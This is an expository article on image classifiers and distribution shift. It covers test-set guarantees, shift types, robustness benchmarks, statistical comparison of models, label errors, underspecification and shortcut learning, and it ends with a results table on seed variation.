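# Generalisation of convolutional image classifiers beyond their training distribution, and what an ordinary test set misses

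## Convolutional classifiers, test sets and shifted data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or "tumour". Convolutional neural networks have been the standard kind for much of the time since the early 2010s. Developers usually judge such a network by its test accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly in an ordinary test set, which comes from the same source as the training images but isn't used in training. Hospitals and wildlife ecologists then run the network on pictures from another scanner, another camera or a later year. Machine learning researchers have long asked how well test accuracy predicts performance on such pictures, and most of their experiments use either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet,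 in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From pixels to class probabilities

The network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The first layer passes small filters over this grid. A typical filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 27 weights. At each patch, the layer multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. It uses the same 27 weights at every position (hence "shared filters"), so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to it in any other. Each layer has many filters and produces one grid per filter. Pooling then shrinks the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height and discards some information about exact position. After many rounds of filtering and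 pooling, a final layer turns the remaining numbers into one score per class.

Weight sharing gives the network some built-in tolerance to movement across the frame, but no comparable tolerance to fog, blur or dim light. Any tolerance to those comes from training.

The softmax function converts the scores z₁, …, z_k into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) describe the network as a model of p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x, and use the largest probability as its confidence. A baseline network is a single network trained in the standard way, with its confidence measured in this way. Uncertainty-aware networks are built or adjusted to improve calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its chance of being correct.

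Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the listed classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so a picture that matches every class badly can still produce a confident answer.

An architecture is the fixed plan of a network's computation, including the number of layers, the filter sizes, where pooling happens and which layers connect to which. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that skip over layers, is one architecture. The vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch bears on the others, is another. The training recipe is separate from the architecture and includes the optimisation algorithm, the number of passes through the data and any random cropping or recolouring of the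 images. The training data are also separate, as is the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, varied all of these across more than 3,000 trained models. Published networks with different architectures often differ in recipe and training data as well, so comparing two of them may not isolate the effect of architecture.

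### What the ordinary test set guarantees

Suppose the training images and labels come from a probability distribution D, the training distribution. We want to know the network's accuracy over all of D, but we can't compute it because we only have samples from D. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual remedy, which is to draw a finite test set S from D and use the network's accuracy on S to estimate its accuracy on D. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is at most about ±1 percentage point. This guarantee doesn't require any understanding of how the network works.

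It has two conditions. The network must be independent of S, which fails to some degree whenever developers tune their settings by looking at test results. And future images must come from D. Recht and colleagues make the conditions visible by splitting the difference between the error L on an old test set S and on a new one S′, drawn from some distribution D′:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

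The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which combines the effect of tuning on the old test set with sampling error. The last is sampling error alone, which shrinks as the new test set grows. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which the guarantee does not cover and which more images from D can neither reduce nor measure.

Classical theory does offer something for the middle bracket. For a network f,

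|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d is a distance between the two distributions, for example the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one event. The event "f labels this image correctly" is one event among the many, so its probability cannot change by more than the largest change, and the bound follows at once.

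The bound is weak because the maximum runs over every event, including ones that have no bearing on classification. Take a set of clear photographs and copies of them with artificial fog. The event "this picture has artificial fog" has probability near zero in the first set and near one in the second, so d is close to 1 and the bound allows the two accuracies to differ by almost 100 points. Even a small d does not help much with ranking. Suppose d is 0.1 and two networks score 92% and 90% on D. On D′ the first may score anywhere from 82% to 100% and the second from 80% to 100%. The bound guarantees that the first network stays ahead only if its lead on D is more than 2d, here 20 points. In practice d is also unknown because, as Recht and colleagues remark, researchers usually lack a precise definition of either distribution.

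Later theorists replaced total variation with distances that count only the differences a given family of classifiers could detect. This narrows the band of possible accuracies on D′, but the band still lies around the accuracy on D. Miller and colleagues point out that such bounds make accuracy on D′ predictable only where it nearly equals accuracy on D. The bounds cannot describe a case in which every network loses a lot of accuracy but the networks keep the same ranking, so experiments have to settle whether this happens.

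### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of images x and labels y can change in several ways, because it factors as either P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y).

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of driving at night, when the pictures are darker but the categories are the same. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a wildlife camera photographs far fewer deer after a cull, but each deer looks the same as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If pathologists adopt a stricter rule for what counts as tumour, an identical slide may get a different label, and a network that classified it correctly under the old rule would then be wrong.

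Real shifts rarely fit a single type exactly. Even blur, the textbook example of covariate shift, is only approximately one. A blurred image keeps the label of the sharp original, but strong enough blur removes the detail needed to justify that label.

Researchers in this field use some terms inconsistently. "Semantic shift" means a changed relationship between inputs and labels in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, but the arrival of new classes in another survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). "Out-of-distribution" is more confusing because it covers two test situations, which Ovadia and colleagues separate. Shifted data are images of the classes the network was trained on, taken from a different distribution, and the correct label is still the image's class. Unknown-class data are images whose true class is not one of the training classes, so the network has no correct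 label to give. Accuracy is undefined for these images, so Ovadia and colleagues examine only how confident the network is.

Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, objects to the shared term for this reason and adds that the two demands may conflict. A network made tolerant of unusual appearance may also accept more unfamiliar objects with high certainty, and one made quick to reject unfamiliar objects may reject a foggy picture of a dog. Good results on one kind of data are therefore poor evidence about the other. Spratling also calls the boundary between "in" and "out" of distribution arbitrary, since every image outside the training set is new to the network. This slightly overstates the case for an ordinary test set, because randomly splitting one collection puts both parts in the same distribution by construction.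 The complaint is fair for pictures obtained in any other way.

### Building the test collections

The most widely used shifted data are synthetic. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by algorithmically applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, which serve as the ordinary test set. There are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four "weather" effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Some experiments report 16 or 19 kinds because there are four optional extras. Every corrupted image has a clean original, so a drop in accuracy cannot come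 from harder subjects.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train on clean images and discourage training on the corruptions. To calculate the usual score, mean corruption error, researchers add up a network's errors over the five severities of each corruption, divide by AlexNet's total for that corruption (AlexNet is a convolutional network from 2012), and average the results over the 15 kinds. A network can get a good score merely by being accurate on clean images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first and so measures how much the corruptions increase a network's error.

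To build ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, making no deliberate changes. They took photos from Flickr, as before, with a similar range of upload dates, and had crowd workers follow the original labelling instructions. This produced 10,000 new images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same parent collection, and two of the researchers acted as the original student labellers. They found it "astonishingly hard" to replicate the old distributions, and traced much of the difficulty to the cleaning step, where people decide which candidate images are good enough to keep.

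*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately departs from the conventions of web photography. Chairs in ImageNet mostly stand upright, in rooms, at eye level. For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomised the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 classes, and an ImageNet network can be scored on the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid adjusting any model on its images.

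Neither corruption software nor posed chairs tell a hospital much about its new scanner. For that there is WILDS, a suite of ten datasets from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, which assigns each example to a domain such as a hospital or a camera and then tests on new domains, on a changed mixture of old ones, or on both. Three of its image datasets come up often:

- Camelyon17-WILDS has about 456,000 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to say whether a patch contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital absent from training. Differences in how laboratories stain their slides are probably the main source of variation.
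- iWildCam-WILDS has about 203,000 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 camera traps, with separate traps for training and testing. Lighting, angle and vegetation differ between traps, and so do the relative numbers of animals, so covariate and label shift arrive together.
- FMoW-WILDS has satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.

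Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only shifts that cause a substantial drop in performance, and left out several realistic ones that did not. WILDS is good for studying failures, but this selection bias makes it of little use for estimating how common they are.

To test their CIFAR-10 networks on unknown classes, Ovadia and colleagues used images from SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 digits that come from house numbers in Google Street View, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page. The version in the TensorFlow catalogue crops them to 32 × 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so they fit the network without alteration. A CIFAR-10 network has to assign each digit to one of its ten classes, such as truck or frog, and ideally does so with low confidence.

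### When web-scale training swallows the test

All of this assumes that the network's training data is known. Many current classifiers are pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images and then trained further on the task at hand. Miller and colleagues noted in 2021 that such pretraining blurs the meaning of "in-distribution". A collection is shifted only relative to a particular training set, which for most of the collections above was ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

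The simplest form of the problem is duplication. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for near-duplicates of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set. They found near-duplicates for 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. They then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet image is, and retrained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on the rest. Accuracy fell only a little on most test sets, which suggested that CLIP's performance did not mainly come from training on images similar to the test images.

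A year after their pruning study, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that removing close matches to particular drawings leaves millions of other drawings in the training data. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the pruned data were still "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to extract 57 million images that were almost purely photographs. CLIP trained on those images scored 17.8% on cleaned-up rendition test sets, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random 57 million LAION images. On photographs the photo-only model did slightly better, 39.7% against 37.0%.

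The random sample also contained many ambiguous pictures, such as collages, that the strict filter had removed, so this comparison changes two things at once. A cleaner run replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, keeping the total size the same, and the score rose to 40.8%. Most of the apparent generalisation to drawings came from having drawings in the training data. CLIP's image encoder in these runs was a vision transformer, but the mechanism does not depend on this, and the same doubt would apply to a convolutional network pretrained on the same pictures.

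Corruptions have the same weakness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the LAION data for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. Their replacement test set, also called LAION-C, uses six distortions meant to be too odd to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, break it up with digital glitches, or lay a checkerboard of light and dark over it. Each distortion is applied at five intensities to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, which makes just over 131,000 pictures.

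Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C lies outside the distribution of web images, partly because models find it harder than ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence, since an image can be hard to classify without being novel. Their better evidence is a standard measure of distance between the features of two image sets, which is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The distortions that make LAION-C novel also make it less realistic, since a hospital, for example, would never receive a scan made of stickers.

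The older collections are still in use. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on predicting classifier failures, tests on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. These remain a sound choice for a network trained on ImageNet alone. Ranking such a network against a web-pretrained one is a problem, however, because the web-pretrained network's training data may have included images like those in the test.

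Another solution is to take new photographs, which no earlier training set can contain. ImageNet-ES shows ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographs the screen under controlled light and camera settings, and ImageNet-ES-Diverse does the same with printed banners. Both were made to capture the effects of real cameras, and their subjects still come from ImageNet, so they solve the problem only in part. Accuracy on such a set also depends partly on how its makers set up the camera. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the source pictures afresh and varied only the size of the print and the zoom of the camera. With the camera on automatic exposure, average accuracy over 12 model configurations ranged from 53.9% for small prints without zoom to 87.6% for large prints with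 zoom. On the released ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs of the same 20 pictures it was 28.4%, though the lighting was not physically matched. Twenty pictures is a small sample, but a spread of more than 30 points from print size and zoom alone is hard to attribute to chance.

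## How small a difference a test set can detect

An ordinary test set can be too small to reveal a difference between two networks. Test accuracy is an estimate from a sample, so two networks' scores will differ somewhat by chance alone.

### Standard error and paired comparison

Suppose a network labels a random image from the training distribution correctly with probability p. Score each test image 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average squared distance of this score from its mean p is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent images add, so the number of correct images out of n has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error, the typical distance between test accuracy and p, is

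√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n test images is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 94% accuracy, this is about 1.1 percentage points with 500 images and 0.24 points with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many images. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) resampled the data of three classification tasks many times and found a spread close to the one this formula gives.

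Suppose two networks score 94.1% and 93.6% on 10,000 images, with standard errors of 0.236 and 0.245 percentage points. If they were tested on separate samples of images, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.236² + 0.245²), or 0.34 points. The 0.5-point gap would then be about 1.5 standard errors, and two equally accurate networks would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

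But both networks were tested on the same images, so we can compare their results image by image. Suppose both are right on 9,160 images and both wrong on 390, while 250 are right only for the first network and 200 only for the second. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) recommends McNemar's test for this situation. The test uses only the 450 images that exactly one network gets right. If the networks were equally accurate, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either network, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √450, about 21. The observed difference is 50, or about 2.4 standard deviations, and chance would produce a difference at least this large less than 2% of the time. Dietterich's version squares the statistic and includes a small correction for whole-number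 counts, which gives (50 − 1)²/450 ≈ 5.3, above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

Pairing helps because networks fail on many of the same images. A test set that happens to be hard lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, the networks would disagree on about 1,150 images instead of 450. The noise would then be √1,150, or about 34 images, and the gap of 50 images would be about 1.5 times the noise, as in the separate-samples calculation. If exactly one network is right on a share d of the n test images, the smallest gap that reaches significance is about 1.96√(d/n).

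| Test images | Smallest significant gap, separate samples (both near 94%) | Smallest significant gap, same images (4.5% disagreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.66 points | 0.42 points |
| 50,000 | 0.29 points | 0.19 points |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a true gap exactly at the threshold will measure below it in half of all samples. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example with a true gap of 2 points between two models that disagree more often than ours. With 500 test items, McNemar's test detects the gap only about 25% of the time, and when it does, the measured gap is on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 items, it detects the gap nearly 80% of the time, and the measured gap is then on average only 1.1 times the true one.

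### One run per architecture

McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks. In Dietterich's example, that is enough for a company that will build one fixed classifier into an instrument for sorting blood cells. A claim that one architecture is better than another covers all the networks that training might have produced with other seeds and other training images. One run of each architecture gives no information about how much those networks vary. Dietterich accepts McNemar's test for algorithms that take too much computation to run more than once, but only on the assumption that this variation is small.

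Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured it by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the luckiest run beat the unluckiest by 1.4 points. (The range was 0.5 points for 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).)

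Very little of this spread reflects real differences in quality. When Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Jordan estimates that accuracy over the whole distribution varies between seeds by 0.033 points. The rest of the spread arises because different seeds get different borderline images right, and these differences don't quite balance out on a finite test set. Choosing the best of many seeds by test accuracy therefore gains almost nothing.

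The difference between two of Jordan's runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.149, or 0.21 points. McNemar's test uses a standard deviation of √450 images out of 10,000, which is also 0.21 points. The test therefore already allows for most of the seed noise when training is this stable, but nobody can tell from one run whether it is. When Jordan cut training from 64 passes through the data to 4, the standard deviation of true accuracy rose to 0.52 points. A half-point gap between single runs would then mean very little, however large the test set.

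The number of seeds needed to compare two architectures depends on the accuracy gap between them. If accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation s, the gap between two averages of k runs has a standard error of s√(2/k). Detecting a true gap g 80% of the time takes roughly 16(s/g)² runs of each architecture. If s is 0.15 points, a gap of 0.2 points takes 9 runs each and a gap of 0.1 takes 36. The formula assumes s is known, and three runs, a common choice, are too few to estimate it. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares variants of a recognition system over three seeds. One pair differs by 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to +0.82.

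Training with more random seeds doesn't remove the sampling error from the test images, because every run is tested on the same ones. It also doesn't capture every other source of variation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data changed results more than any other factor they tried, and that changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. In their simulations, comparing single runs wrongly identified one method as better about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the differences large enough to matter. Counting how often one method beat the other over 50 runs, while also varying the data splits and other random choices, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

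The amount of training data can also change which method ranks higher. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the order of Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, two uncertainty-aware methods, reversed as the training set grew. They studied small regression tasks with 30 to 500 training examples, not image classification.

### Claims of superiority in medical imaging

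Medical test sets are often far smaller than CIFAR-10's. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical imaging conference. More than 80% of the classification papers put the winning method's results in bold, and 13% tested whether the win was statistically significant. The median test set had 500 images, and the median gap between the top two methods was 1 point.

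Christodoulou and colleagues took the 43 classification papers with enough detail and calculated the probability, given the reported scores, that the second-ranked method is really at least as accurate as the first. This probability cannot exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher. It was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58% of them. They estimate that detecting a 1-point improvement requires a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images.

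The 86% is the share of papers with weak evidence, and the share with false claims is certainly lower. The calculation uses the same four counts as McNemar's test, but papers rarely report how often both methods are right, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to guess. They assumed 67% of images, the median from their own trials of five architectures on 12 medical tasks. Where the reported accuracies made 67% impossible, they used the nearest possible value. For methods scoring 94% and 93%, that value is 87%, which implies that the two never fail on the same image and so disagree on 13% of images. Real networks share many failures, so this overstates the noise. With 500 images it gives a probability of about 27% that the ranking is wrong, whereas a disagreement rate of 4.5% gives about 15%. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with 83% in place of 67%, but 83% is also impossible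 for methods above roughly 92% accuracy. The 58% figure may therefore well be too high. The 86% figure is more reliable, because a typical paper's probability of a wrong ranking stays above 5% even with the lower disagreement rate.

Their model leaves out variation between seeds, which makes the detectable gap look smaller than it is. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 1 point to each method. In their simulation, one method then had to lead by more than 3 points for readers to be confident of the ranking, and no test set was large enough to confirm a 1-point lead. However, the 1-point standard deviation comes from studies with fewer than 200 test images. Jordan's result suggests that much of the spread on such small sets is sampling noise, which the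 model already included. Sanchez and colleagues also expect the variation to be smaller on large test sets.

### Wrong labels and the ceiling

The formula for the standard error assumes that the labels are correct. Dietterich notes that if a fixed share of test images have random wrong labels, no algorithm can get its error below that share.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with help from model predictions. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes.

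Networks can nevertheless score higher than these errors seem to allow, because the errors are not random. Among images with a valid class, 8.6% of the old labels are wrong, so a network that always named an object in the picture would score at most 91.4% on the old labels. EVA-02, a vision transformer, scores 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. It therefore nearly matches a perfect network on the old labels, even though it is wrong on about one image in twelve by the new ones. Nearly 3 points of its score on the old labels must come from agreeing with wrong labels, presumably because the training labels contain similar mistakes.

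Such errors can change a ranking. On the old labels, EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, leads SigLIP 2, a transformer trained to match images with text, by 1.25 points, which is far outside sampling error on 48,000 images. On the new labels SigLIP 2 leads by 0.2 points, too small a gap to tell which model is better. SigLIP 2 also leads on images with a single label, so the change isn't explained by the new scoring, which accepts any object in the picture. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier relabelling of 625 classes by the same group, which moved the largest EfficientNetV2 from third place to fifth among 13 models.

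As networks improve, label errors make up a larger share of their remaining errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new ImageNet labels to check the mistakes of 66 networks trained on ImageNet. The label is wrong for 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassifies, and for 61% of the images that all 66 networks misclassify. Only 11% of the images that all 66 misclassify show a single, correctly labelled object. Building a harder test set from images that current networks fail on, a common response to a saturated benchmark, therefore risks collecting label errors.

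CIFAR-10 has cleaner labels but also far better scores. About 0.8% of its test labels, some 80 images, differ from the most common answer among roughly 50 human voters. The best classifier in Guo's study is also marked wrong on 0.8% of the images. A typical CIFAR-10 network in the study is marked wrong on only about half of the mislabelled images and predicts the wrong label on the rest. If the same is true of the best classifier, around 40 of its 80 errors are errors in the labels. Scores of 99.0% and 99.2% differ by 20 images, so label errors alone could determine which classifier ranks higher.

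### What a larger test set cannot add

Relabelling and adding images would both improve an estimate of accuracy on the training distribution, but they would reveal little about kinds of image that are rare in it. Suppose one image in 1,000 is foggy, and two networks differ in accuracy by 20 percentage points on foggy images but are equally accurate on the rest. Their overall accuracies then differ by 0.02 points. At a disagreement rate of 4.5%, detecting this gap would take more than four million test images. The usual 10,000 would include only about ten foggy ones. If the training distribution contains no foggy images, neither does any test set drawn from it, and enlarging the test set will not reveal the difference.

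## Equal test accuracy with different behaviour on shifted data

If a test set of 10,000 images contains only ten foggy ones, two networks can get the same score on it and still handle fog very differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies a general form of this problem, underspecification, as a key reason why trained models fail in use. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many networks that have equal test accuracy but behave differently elsewhere.

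### The set of near-equal networks

Let F be the set of all networks that one architecture can express, one for each setting of its weights. The risk of a network f is its average loss over the training distribution D,

R_D(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is simply one minus accuracy. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal networks form the set

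F* = {f ∈ F : R_D(f) ≤ min R_D + ε}

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different members of F*. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details. Jordan multiplied a single random weight of a small CIFAR-10 network by 1.001 before training. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds.

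Nobody can list F* for a real network because the risk over all of D is unknown, so researchers use error on a finite test set instead. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the "Rashomon set" as all models whose test error is at most ε above that of a satisfactory reference model. Retraining with new seeds finds only the models in this set that ordinary training reaches. The full set can be much larger, since the method in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) finds predictive features that standard training ignores.

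### Two equally good features

Suppose half of the training photographs show cows and half show camels. The animal's shape, as far as a network can detect it, indicates the right label in 95% of the photographs. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) also indicates the right label in 95%, and the two features are wrong independently of each other. Network f uses only shape and network g uses only background, so both are 95% accurate on D.

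No combination of the two features is more accurate than either alone. Both are right on 90.25% of the photographs and both are wrong on 0.25%. They conflict on the other 9.5%, where each is equally likely to be right, so any rule for choosing between them is right on half of these and has a total accuracy of 95%. Accuracy on an ordinary test set therefore gives no reason to prefer f to g, however large the set is. If the same animals are photographed in a zoo, where the background is unrelated to the species, f still scores 95% but g falls to 50%.

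If the background is instead right in 98% of the training photographs, the example becomes a different problem. When the features conflict, the background is now right more often than the shape (4.9% of all photographs against 1.9%), so the most accurate network on D has to follow the background. D'Amour and colleagues, in the 2022 journal version of their paper, distinguish underspecification from this structural mismatch between the training distribution and the intended use. In a structural mismatch, a large ordinary test set does rank f and g, but in the wrong order for the zoo. The developer must accept lower test accuracy or collect different training data. In an underspecified problem, some network does well both on D and at the zoo, and the developer needs another test or constraint to find it.

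The choice of loss can decide which of the two problems a developer has. Training usually minimises a loss on the predicted probabilities. In the original example, a network that uses both features can have a lower loss than f or g, because it can be 99.7% confident when the features agree and 50% confident when they conflict. In the zoo, this network scores only 72.5% if it guesses at random when they conflict. The problem is therefore underspecified when networks are judged by accuracy, but it is a structural conflict when they are judged by the training loss, because the network with the lowest loss on D relies partly on the background.

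### Disagreements that test accuracy misses

Let a be the probability that f is right and g is wrong on an image from D, and b the probability of the reverse. Images on which both are right or both are wrong add nothing to the accuracy gap, so

|acc_D(f) − acc_D(g)| = |a − b| ≤ a + b ≤ P_D(f ≠ g)

The gap in accuracy between two networks cannot exceed the probability that they give different labels. It can be far smaller, and test accuracy can miss important disagreements.

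The disagreements may be rare. Suppose f and g differ only on a region A of foggy photographs, which has probability 0.001 under D. Their accuracies on D then differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and only the ten or so foggy images in the test set can show that f and g differ.

The same inequality holds on a shifted distribution D′, but A may have any probability under D′. If half of the images from D′ lie in A, the gap can reach 50 points. Only a limit on the severity of the shift can prevent this. If no image is more than r times as likely under D′ as under D, then P_D′(A) ≤ r · P_D(A). A new mixture of familiar cameras might have an r of 3, which would keep the gap to at most 0.3 points. For the probability of A to rise from 0.001 under D to 0.5 under D′, r must be at least 500, and no finite r exists for a shift that adds artificial fog never seen in D.

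Disagreements can also cancel out, even when they are common. In the original cow-and-camel example, a and b are both 4.75%, so the networks disagree on about 950 of 10,000 ordinary test images but have the same expected accuracy. In the zoo, a rises to 47.5% and b falls to 2.5%, so their expected accuracies differ by 45 points. A developer could have found the 950 images beforehand, without labels, by comparing the two networks' predictions on each image, but not by comparing their total scores.

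### Shortcut learning

Network g has learned a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The ordinary test set had the same pattern, and the network did well on it. On images where position no longer indicated the class, its accuracy fell to chance.

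At least three rules would pass the ordinary test in that experiment: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. More pictures of the same kind could not distinguish these rules. The network was fully connected, with separate weights for every position. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from using position as a shortcut.

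Convolutional networks can also learn other shortcuts. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail on cows at the beach, and many rely so heavily on texture that they label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions, but its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals.

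Shortcuts are often easier to learn than the intended rule. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual training loss encourages networks to stop learning once they find a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation algorithm favours simple functions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this in a simplified setting. The intended feature is an "exclusive or" of two inputs, so neither input is informative without the other. The misleading feature is simpler, and during training it competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it.

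*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data, and finds that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, so repairing a single layer probably won't remove it. The early layers contribute mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and the late layers by losing the intended one.

Shortcut learning can occur without visible underspecification. If every seed produces a network like g, the retrained networks agree with each other and all fail in the zoo. A small spread between seeds is therefore no evidence that a network will perform well on shifted data.

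### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also tested 30 BiT networks, which are larger convolutional networks pretrained on 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights and differed in the seed used for fine-tuning and in how the new last layer was initialised. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

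| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

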